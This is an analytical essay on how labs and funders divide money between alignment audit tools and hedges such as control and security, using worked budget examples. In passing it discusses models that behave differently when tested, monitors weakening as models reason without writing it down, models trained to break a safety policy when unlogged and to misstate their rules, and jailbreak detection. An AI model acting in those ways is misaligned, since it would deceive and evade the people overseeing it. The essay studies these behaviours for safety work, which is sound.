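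Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. On 19 October 2026 it retired the only goal under the alignment heading, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", which covered the use of interpretability in alignment assessments. The goal was named after the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave.

Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals are most useful for alignment. The company is clearly still doing interpretability research. It said that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards include evidence from it. However, the audits of Mythos 5 showed that evidence can appear in a system card without changing a decision.

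Other parts of the goal had gone less well. Anthropic had used model organisms to test its own arguments that its models were aligned, but less extensively than it had intended. It had also checked a sample of its training data and rewards against the Constitution. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found only problems that existing reviews were already catching. Stopping saved effort, but the check might have found nothing new because it missed the same problems the existing reviews did.

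The roadmap still contains five goals with dates:

| Goal | Target date | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Governance |
| Record critical AI development inside the company and have AI search the records for trouble | 1 January 2027 | Control |
| Investigate attacks by users with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Protection against misuse |
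| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Governance |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Protection against theft and sabotage |

All five are closer to hedges than to audit tools, but the table doesn't measure how Anthropic spends its money. The company uses the roadmap mainly to push through work that needs many departments to cooperate, and an interpretability team can do much of its research without that cooperation. In May, Anthropic was undertaking a major project on data retention but decided not to set a new goal for it, because it thought its internal processes would keep the project moving.

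Some goals are also much easier to specify than others. Anthropic met one such goal early by building an automated system to attack the filters that block requests about biological weapons. It could compare the system with outside contestants, who had already tried to beat the same filters for prizes. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. No similar contest could establish that an alignment audit had found everything important. A company that wants goals it can show it has met will therefore tend to choose hedges, whatever it thinks of auditing.

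Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and its roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the things the company expects to have in place by then. Since the retirement, no dated goal supports that expectation, so it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the company is late.

The two policy goals, both added on the day of the retirement, could help auditing as well as hedging. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with deeper access to its models and internal information than visiting testers usually get. With enough access, they could use white-box tools that outsiders otherwise can't apply to the newest models. Anthropic plans to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that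 OpenAI has also announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluation.

The framework on pace is meant for a world in which AI speeds up AI research so much that safety measures can't keep up. In the budget model, slower AI development raises *p*, the chance that auditing matures in time, so a policy that slowed development would make white-box research more valuable without funding any of it. But Anthropic has promised only to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, and a proposal wouldn't slow development until governments acted on it.

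The roadmap also shows that hedges can be late. Isolating a model's computers from outside networks is among the protections that depend least on auditing. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive, and it postponed the project to speed up ordinary security work. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, but had put other work ahead of the matching physical security. The simple model assumes that hedges work whether or not auditing matures, but a funder should separately estimate the probability that isolation will be ready in time.

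According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), the interpretability team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has moved substantially towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, by mid-2028 at the latest. It is concentrating on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

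Lindsey attributes the change mostly to need. Black-box monitoring may become less reliable as models do more thinking that they don't write down, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The company has also had real incidents to explain, and investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey reasonably calls these natural questions for interpretability, but white-box tools gave only inconclusive answers about Mythos 5.

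The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both want results that developers can use soon, so the contrast commentators used to draw between Anthropic's ambition and Google DeepMind's retreat is much weaker. The move towards shorter projects also fits Anthropic's view that AI could automate research as soon as early 2027.

The two decisions aren't independent evidence, though. Google DeepMind's announcement opened with its motivating example, an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. The two teams read the same papers and respond to the same disappointments. A funder should give their agreement more weight than one team's decision, but less than twice as much.

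### OpenAI's mix of methods

OpenAI uses behavioural methods on current models and is trying, over the longer term, to understand models fully. Its best-known behavioural method is chain-of-thought monitoring, which it has required in much of its training and testing since the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches the company currently invests in. Its researchers run fixed tests for known problems, such as getting around restrictions or misleading users. They watch how models behave in training and real use, and they have AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. During reinforcement learning, they track warnings of misalignment from stage to stage to help them decide whether to continue or change a run. These methods rely mainly on what a model does and writes.

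An OpenAI study of metagaming, which is reasoning about what a test is designed to detect, partly supports the behavioural approach. Models that did a lot of it obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Most people would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when tested. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests ranked models usefully even though the scores could be wrong. That ranking helps in choosing between two models, but it doesn't establish that the better one is safe.

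Meanwhile, Leo Gao's team at OpenAI has trained small models to be easy to interpret and is trying to explain them completely. Pursuing both approaches is reasonable, since Gao's research is unlikely to help with next year's release but might still work if models stop writing down their reasoning. Without staff numbers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is seriously committed to both or has one large programme and a few interested researchers.

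OpenAI may also buy some of this expertise. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI spent months in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

Cammarata disputes the standard view that single neurons rarely represent single ideas. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined had one main function, often with a few related minor ones. If he is right, researchers may not need to replace neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features before they start explaining a network. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the research important but thinks people have exaggerated it, and warns against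 comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. One observer noticed that many of the most excited reactions came from OpenAI employees outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Gao, were calmer.

The talks with Goodfire are therefore hard to interpret. Altman may have recognised a real advance early, or he may have been impressed by a claim that specialists found less surprising. An acquisition might not increase the field's total effort, since it would mostly move people who already do this work. It would also leave outside auditors with one fewer independent company to hire.

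### What funders pay for

The Alignment Project, led by AISI, pools money from governments, companies and charities. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund had over £27 million available and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. That averages roughly £450,000 a project if the first round used the whole fund, and less if AISI kept some for the second. Researchers also get computing power, and AISI's scientists advise them.

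The announcement doesn't divide the 60 projects by type of research. It describes alignment as getting advanced AI to act reliably as people intend, which could include audit tools, control and new training methods. The advisory board is similarly broad. Most members are computer scientists, but it also includes a psychology and neuroscience researcher, and Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, which is best known for its work on control. It would therefore be a mistake to count the whole £27 million as money for either auditing or hedges. Another funder looking for gaps would have to check which projects would still be useful if auditing failed.

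The largest known philanthropic funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving staff expect about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, according to their recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. By comparison, the couple gave just over $600 million to all causes in the 2025 financial year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

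Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas in its call for technical research. It starred its favourites, including work on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, and used a dagger for areas in which it would set a high bar. These marks can be more informative than a funding total because they show where the funder thinks the next dollar would do most good, whereas a total also depends on who applied.

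Coefficient now puts more emphasis on starting organisations. Its Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams (Astral Codex Ten, *Open Thread 451*). Coefficient also funds Redwood, which is known for its work on control and was one of the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Redwood's grant is $36 million (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), which is about as much as the whole Alignment Project fund.

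Smaller programmes also support safety work. *Funding*, a directory for people seeking grants, lists a Schmidt Sciences programme for research on how to understand, predict and control risks from frontier AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits on the company's training service to people who study open-weight models.

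| Programme | Latest figure | Fits audit tools or hedges? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, all AI grants | About $1 billion expected from Good Ventures in 2026 | Both |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in the fund | Both |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $5 million a grant | Both |
| Astralis Foundation | About $10 million in total | Hedges, through governance |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits a grant | Both |

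Some of these figures are totals and others are limits on a single grant, so they aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that Coefficient's priorities affect the field's overall split more than those of the other programmes combined. If its staff misjudge *p*, the smaller funders can't easily correct the mistake.

Staffing estimates, such as Ho's and Nanda's for interpretability, are also imprecise. Most of the field could change direction in a year without outsiders being able to measure the change.

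### Whether money is still the constraint

For a long time, people in AI safety disagreed about whether the field lacked money or good ways to spend it, and the answer has changed more than once. The blogger thezvi has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants in three rounds, and compares them in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. In 2021 worthy applicants were hard to find. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 many good organisations were growing beyond what the fund could support.

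In 2026 the shortage appears to have moved to grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. If the number of grantmakers stayed the same, each would then direct about $17 million to $33 million a year on average.

Much of a grantmaker's job is finding projects to fund. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* denies that grantmakers mainly sort through proposals, and *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertises for recruiters to find people who could start organisations the field lacks. Coefficient says it hasn't received good applications to fill some important gaps. Searching for founders takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications does.

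These accounts come from people who are trying to hire grantmakers and so have a reason to emphasise the shortage. But Coefficient also closed a call for proposals because it didn't have enough staff to keep it open while looking for founders, and a funder with money to give wouldn't normally do that just to draw attention to a shortage.

A shortage of staff time changes which grants are best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $2 million grant to an established interpretability group takes 50 hours to arrange, while starting a new control organisation with the same amount takes 200 hours but removes three times as much risk. The control organisation is the better choice if money is scarce. If the grantmaker's hours are scarce and money isn't, the interpretability grant is better, because it removes a third more risk per hour of work. Funders short of staff time will therefore tend to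 favour whichever side already has large, well-run groups, even if they believe the other side matters more. Hiring another grantmaker could then improve the split more than refining the estimate of *p* would.

When good projects run out quickly, each extra grant does much less than the one before. This pushes the best split towards even, as the earlier comparison of curves showed. A funder who can't find a second good control project should probably pay for a first-rate audit project rather than a mediocre control project.

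Governance may reach its limit first. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers go public, and many of them to spend some of that money on American AI policy. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations, and most of them think alike about tactics. Leicht worries that channelling so much money through so few groups would provoke a backlash. Additional spending on a hedge could then do harm, a possibility that none of the simple model's curves includes. He recommends building a wider range of organisations before the money arrives.

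The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Astral Codex Ten reports is aiming to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to reach 30 to 100 by September. With 100, it would be more than half the size of the entire interpretability field in 2025, by some estimates. But experienced people have to supervise newcomers and help them choose good problems. Funders may also be able to buy research more directly by paying for AI agents, at least where progress is easy to measure.

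The shortage differs between countries. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety work in China has almost no money. The country has hundreds of billionaires, but charities must work under Communist Party leadership, which makes independent organisations hard to fund. Graduates who care about AI risk usually have to find other work. An extra $100,000 might therefore achieve more there than in San Francisco, if a donor could find a lawful way to spend it.

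Money could also become scarce again. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, but Stan points out that this projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. If 5% of that money went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient expects from Good Ventures in 2026.

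Anthropic has since gone public, and the risk now is a fall in prices. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked a few well-informed people how likely the leading laboratories were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported Claude's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure might be higher. Chen suspects that the field's largest donors have much of their wealth invested in AI, so such a fall could force them all to cut their grants in the same year.

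One of the people he asked suggested that this might not matter much, because money would be less useful in such a world. That is plausible for hedges, since a crash would probably mean slower progress and less immediate danger. It is less convincing for audit tools, because slow research would have a better chance of finishing in time if dangerous AI were further away. Suppose *p* rose from 0.2 to 0.5 after a crash, while a funder's budget fell from $100 million to $20 million. The best share of the budget for audit tools would rise from 14% to 50%, but the amount would fall from $14 million to $10 million. A funder can protect against this by selling some AI stock now and using the money for multi-year grants, for which slow white-box research is among the best candidates.

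### Why funders may choose differently from laboratories

A laboratory and a foundation could agree about every number in the model and still be right to spend their money differently. Laboratories can test white-box tools on their newest models every day and have incidents to investigate, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on tools they can use within 18 months. A foundation that paid for the same work would often be subsidising something the laboratory needs anyway, and the laboratory could spend the savings on anything else.

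Research aimed at fully understanding neural networks may be neglected now that two leading teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have moved towards shorter projects. As a rough illustration, suppose laboratories spend $50 million a year on practical interpretability and $2 million on this more ambitious kind, and the square-root curve applies to both. An extra dollar would then do more good in ambitious work as long as that work is more than a fifth as valuable as practical work at equal spending. A funder can therefore think both teams were right to change direction and still support some of the work they moved away from.

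Some funders go much further. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* is by a grantmaker who thinks unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and therefore funds only work that might delay or prevent it. The technical research must be ambitious enough that it might apply even to systems far more capable than people, which excludes most of the work that laboratories fund. Someone who expected most of the risk to come from less capable systems would have little reason to copy this strategy.

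A foundation's grantees can usually look inside only open-weight models, so foundations are better placed to build shared tests, collections of model organisms and tools that work on many different models. Laboratories are better placed to find out whether those tools work on the newest models. Evaluators embedded in laboratories could narrow this difference in access.

Independence is the strongest reason for a funder to pay for work that laboratories could easily afford. An investigator who depends on a company for money may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses it. With a large grant from a funder other than OpenAI, Redwood could help investigate the company. The Alignment Project is a partial alternative. It pools contributions so that no company pays a researcher directly, though OpenAI's £5.6 million is still about a fifth of the fund.

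Philanthropic money isn't completely independent of the industry either. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India put the couple's stake at about $500 million in November 2025. They moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. That stops them from profiting personally, but their foundation will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Stan argues that, across the field, the budget for checking AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Governments can pay evaluators from taxes, which don't rise and fall with AI shares.

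## What early evidence is worth

A funder can pay for a test of audit tools before committing the whole budget, then divide the rest according to the result. For the purpose of this decision, the test is worth paying for only if at least one possible result would change the division and would arrive early enough for the change to matter. A test that doesn't meet these conditions may still be good science.

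### How much a test is worth

In the earlier example with *p* at 0.5, the best choice is an even split, which removes 42.4% of the risk on average. Suppose the funder could find out for certain whether auditing can mature in time. If it can, the best share for audit tools is 80%, and the budget removes 67.1% of the risk. If it can't, everything should go to hedges, which remove 30%. The two cases are equally likely, so a funder who knew the answer would remove 48.5% of the risk on average. The gain over the even split is 6.1 percentage points, which is the most that any test of this question can be worth.

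Real tests make mistakes, so suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. A favourable result raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, and the best share for audit tools is then 72%, which removes 56.6% of the risk. An unfavourable result lowers *p* to 0.2, and the best share is then 14%, which removes 32.3%. Both results are equally likely, so the average is 44.5%. The gain is 2.0 percentage points, a third of the gain from perfect knowledge.

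The money for the test comes out of the same budget. Risk reduction in the model grows with the square root of spending, so spending a fraction *c* of the budget on the test multiplies the result by √(1 − *c*). The test breaks even when

0.445 × √(1 − c) = 0.424

which makes *c* about 0.09. The test therefore pays only if it costs less than about 9% of the budget.

A less accurate test is worth much less. If it is right 65% of the time, the gain falls to about half a point, and the funder should pay no more than about 2% of the budget for it. A test is also worth less to a funder who has nearly decided. If *p* starts at 0.05, even the 80% test is worth at most 1.7% of the budget, because a favourable result would raise the share for audit tools only from 1% to 11%.

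Some tests aren't worth running even if they are free. In the earlier example with a fixed cost, audit tools should get nothing unless *p* is above 25%. If *p* starts at 10% and a test is right 70% of the time, a favourable result raises *p* only to 21%, so the funder gives audit tools nothing whatever the result.

### Late results and slow budgets

The table shows what happens to the gain from the 80% test if the funder splits the money evenly until the result arrives.

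| When the result arrives | Money the funder can still move | Average risk reduction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any spending | All of it | 44.5% | 2.0 points |
| Halfway through the budget | All that remains | 44.3% | 1.9 points |
| Halfway through the budget | A fifth of what remains | 43.5% | 1.1 points |
| With 90% of the budget spent | All that remains | 43.0% | 0.6 points |

Delay alone does little harm at first. Halfway through, the funder has spent a quarter of the budget on audit tools and a quarter on hedges. It can still raise audit tools' share of the total to 72%, though it can no longer limit that share to 14%. Slow reallocation does more harm. If contracts and staff tie up four fifths of the remaining money, the funder loses about half the gain.

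These figures assume that money spent late is as effective as money spent early. Suppose instead that audit research takes so long that only money from the first half of the budget can produce anything in time. The best plan is then to spend the first half on audit tools and the second half on hedges. A test at the midpoint is worth nothing in this case, because the funder should switch to hedges whatever the result. Tests of slow research have to come early to be useful, but that is when they are least accurate.

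### What Google DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would give researchers a readable description of anything happening inside a model. The team measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed a model's activations.

The scores improved, but the team later said it had learned little about the central question in the first six months after a 2023 Anthropic paper made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) popular. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody expected one or knew how good an imperfect one had to be to be useful. The team had no score in mind that would have made it stop the work or double its effort, so the measurements did little to help it decide what to do next.

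Later work suggests that the scores were also misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed random. When detectors could use five features at a time, the partly random versions did only 3–8% worse. The paper also reports that, on artificial data with known true features, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

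The team learned more once it gave SAEs a job that other methods could also do. In work reported in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

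An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time on unfamiliar prompts. Detectors using a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples well. Those using about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

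SAEs did help in one way. They revealed that the harmless training examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have told many of them apart just by detecting question marks. The researchers fixed this before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too. That made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but wouldn't have changed direction because of it alone, and they also had results from other groups. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods on 500 concepts in *AxBench*. The detection score in the table is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is higher for fluent, relevant answers that include the chosen concept.

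| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing features with labelled examples almost eliminated the gap in detection, so bad labels caused much of that failure. It did nothing for steering.

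*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested what SAEs add for someone who already has good tools. For each of 113 detection tasks, the researchers used practice data to choose the best of five standard methods, then chose again with SAE probes among the options. They chose an SAE probe in 14 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly. SAEs didn't help when training examples were scarce either. Two of the researchers also worked on Google DeepMind's comparison, so the two studies are less independent than they look.

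Newer evidence on SAEs is mixed. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) used activations to predict when AI agents would use tools, and raw activations beat SAE features on every reported measure of accuracy in two larger models. The researchers kept the SAE features anyway because people can inspect them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. On Wu and colleagues' steering test, the best-matched features came close to LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, but did worse than prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain probably came from easier concepts, but the original test had still made SAEs look worse than necessary.

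After its own tests, Google DeepMind's team made SAEs a lower priority and turned to other interpretability research, such as comparing models and studying planted flaws. The experiment that counted against SAEs also showed how well linear probes work, so it gave funders a reason to switch between audit tools but little reason to spend less on audit tools overall.

### Tests that could move the split

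To justify moving money between audit tools and hedges, a test has to measure how much white-box methods as a group help find real flaws. Four designs would come closer to measuring this than most existing experiments do.

| Test | Result that favours audit tools | Result that favours hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Blind audits of natural flaws | Auditors with white-box tools find many more flaws, with few false alarms | They find no more than other auditors |
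| Predictions registered before release | White-box tools make forecasts of misbehaviour clearly more accurate | Forecasters miss what happens with or without the tools |
| The same audit on stronger and stronger models | White-box tools keep adding as much, or add more | Audits get worse and white-box tools don't help |
| White-box tools added to the best black-box audit | They find flaws that extra black-box work misses | Extra black-box work finds just as many |

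For a blind audit, one group of researchers would search several models intensively for flaws and keep its findings secret. Two teams would then audit those models for the same length of time, one with white-box tools and one without. Both teams would also get models without those flaws, so the researchers could count false alarms.

The search needn't cost much. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1–2 to investigate each odd behaviour, running 5 to 15 experiments each time, so a hundred investigations would cost at most about $200 in computing fees. But even a hundred flaws would give only a rough estimate of a team's success rate. If the team found 50 of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

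This design could underrate white-box tools. If the first group finds its flaws by black-box methods, its list will leave out the flaws that only white-box tools could find, so the list should include some flaws discovered through incidents. A success could also mislead, because most odd behaviour consists of mistakes that a model has no reason to hide, and a tool that finds these may not find deception.

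Registered predictions do not require a list of flaws. Before a release, auditors would state the probability that the model will do particular things in its first six months, such as attack a system outside its authorised scope. Afterwards, an outsider would compare the forecasts with the incident records. One simple score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For an event that happened, an 80% forecast would score 0.04 and a 50% forecast would score 0.25. If forecasters with white-box tools consistently score lower than those without, the tools provide information that developers could have used before release.

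Serious incidents are too rare to show quickly which auditors forecast well. If one release in ten led to a serious incident, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 releases, and the auditor who predicted the least risk would then score best. Auditors should therefore also predict common, minor events, such as how often a model ignores an access restriction. Developers could fix the problems auditors warn about, which would make correct warnings look wrong, so auditors should also predict how an unchanged copy of the model would behave in a fixed set of tests. Poor monitoring also makes reassuring forecasts look accurate, because the developer records few incidents.

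Repeating an audit on successive generations of models would show whether the tools are keeping up. Researchers would plant the same flaws in the same way each time and run the audit with and without white-box tools. They would need to use both a fixed investigator agent and the newest one, because a better investigator could otherwise hide that the tools were falling behind.

Audits could also seem to improve over time, even if the tools hadn't changed, because a later generation of models explained itself more. Wang and colleagues had an agent audit models with planted biases in clinical decisions. Black-box audits did much better on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias, with a correlation of 0.79 between openness and success. Researchers should record how often each model mentions its flaw and compare models that are equally open about it.

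The most useful of the four tests for setting a budget is probably the one that adds white-box tools to the best black-box audit, because the funder is paying for what those tools add. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Pando*. They trained 720 versions of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy based on details such as whether anyone was logging its actions. Some versions explained their real rule when prompted, some confidently gave a false one, and some had not been trained to explain their rule.

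Every auditing agent saw the same ten decisions by a model and had to predict its other decisions. Some agents also got the output of one white-box tool, and others got the model's explanation. When the explanations were honest, they helped at least as much as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measured how strongly each part of the input affected the decision improved accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. An automated search for a better method then ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours and found only modest improvements.

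This is some evidence that white-box tools add something when a model doesn't explain its own behavior, but the gain was small, and both the model and its rules were simple. Zhong and colleagues gave each agent only one kind of extra help, so they didn't measure what white-box tools add to a full black-box audit. A better study would compare three groups: one using the best black-box methods, one adding white-box tools to those methods, and one spending the same extra money on more black-box work. Without the third group, researchers could mistake the benefit of extra work for a benefit of the tools.

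A weak black-box method can make white-box tools look good. In a March 2025 talk, *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Neel Nanda said the Anthropic game with a hidden objective had been a bit unfair because researchers had spent a year improving SAEs and had not made a similar effort on black-box debugging. He said they had since worked out how to do without SAEs what the SAE teams had done with them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the same pattern in Kantamneni and colleagues' research, where promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong simple method. The opposite mistake is to choose flaws that anyone could spot in the transcript, which leaves white-box tools nothing to add.

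### Rules for moving the money

A funder should decide before a test how each result will change the budget, because people can almost always find reasons to discount a bad result afterwards. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to generalise better than linear probes. When the SAEs did worse, the researchers became unsure whether even a perfect SAE would have beaten the probes. Another interpretability researcher argued that the experiment had tested a general idea about simple classifiers and was only weak evidence about SAEs in particular. Both doubts are reasonable, but they would have been more useful before the experiment, when the team could have chosen a task whose result everyone would accept.

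A rule should specify the measure, the date, the judge and how much money will move. For example, suppose two teams will look for the same 100 natural flaws by the end of next year. If the team with white-box tools finds at least 15 more than the other, audit tools get 63% of the following budget. If it finds fewer than five more, they get 33%. Otherwise the split stays even. The formula gives 63% as the best share when *p* is 0.65 and 33% when *p* is 0.35, so the funder is treating the test as informative but far from decisive. An outsider should count the flaws, since both teams have an interest in the result.

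Google DeepMind's team uses a much faster version of this for its own projects. It tries to learn within about two weeks whether an idea shows promise, and recommends asking someone outside the project to help judge. If researchers still have no useful task for testing their idea, they may extend the deadline once. The team accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer.

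The main objection to such rules is that they could end research that matures slowly. SAEs are a partial example. A funder who abandoned them in early 2025 because of Wu and colleagues' steering scores would have relied on scores that later improved with better labels. Nanda said in the same talk that it is really hard to conclude that a technique isn't worth more work, because somebody might find the missing adjustment tomorrow. But the improved SAEs still performed worse than prompting, so this example doesn't show that abandoning them would have been a mistake.

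A better answer is to adjust the split according to how often a good method would fail the test. Suppose audit tools that will eventually mature pass an early test only 30% of the time, and tools that never will pass it 10% of the time. If *p* starts at 0.5, a failure lowers it only to 0.44, and the best share for audit tools falls from 50% to 43%. A pass raises *p* to 0.75 and the share to 69%. After a hard early test, a funder should therefore cut the audit share slightly if the tools fail and raise it substantially if they pass. A funder who halved the audit budget after such a failure would be greatly overestimating the test's accuracy.

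The objection also weakens as the expected date of dangerous AI gets closer. Nanda said he would find general scientific understanding much less promising if he thought human-level AI was more than 50% likely within two years, which he didn't think then.

Funders can limit the damage from a wrong decision by moving money in steps. In the example where the result came halfway through the budget, moving a tenth of the total budget captured about half the possible gain, because the first money moved does the most good. Funders can also set aside a small share of the budget for slow research and judge it by a slower measure, such as whether explanations of small networks are becoming more accurate.

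A rule can also include conditions for restoring funding. Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAEs if somebody made significant progress on the method's core problems. A funder could make that condition specific, for example by requiring an SAE to beat the best simple method on two tasks chosen in advance. Keeping a few people on the method in the meantime would make a return faster, since rebuilding a disbanded team takes time.
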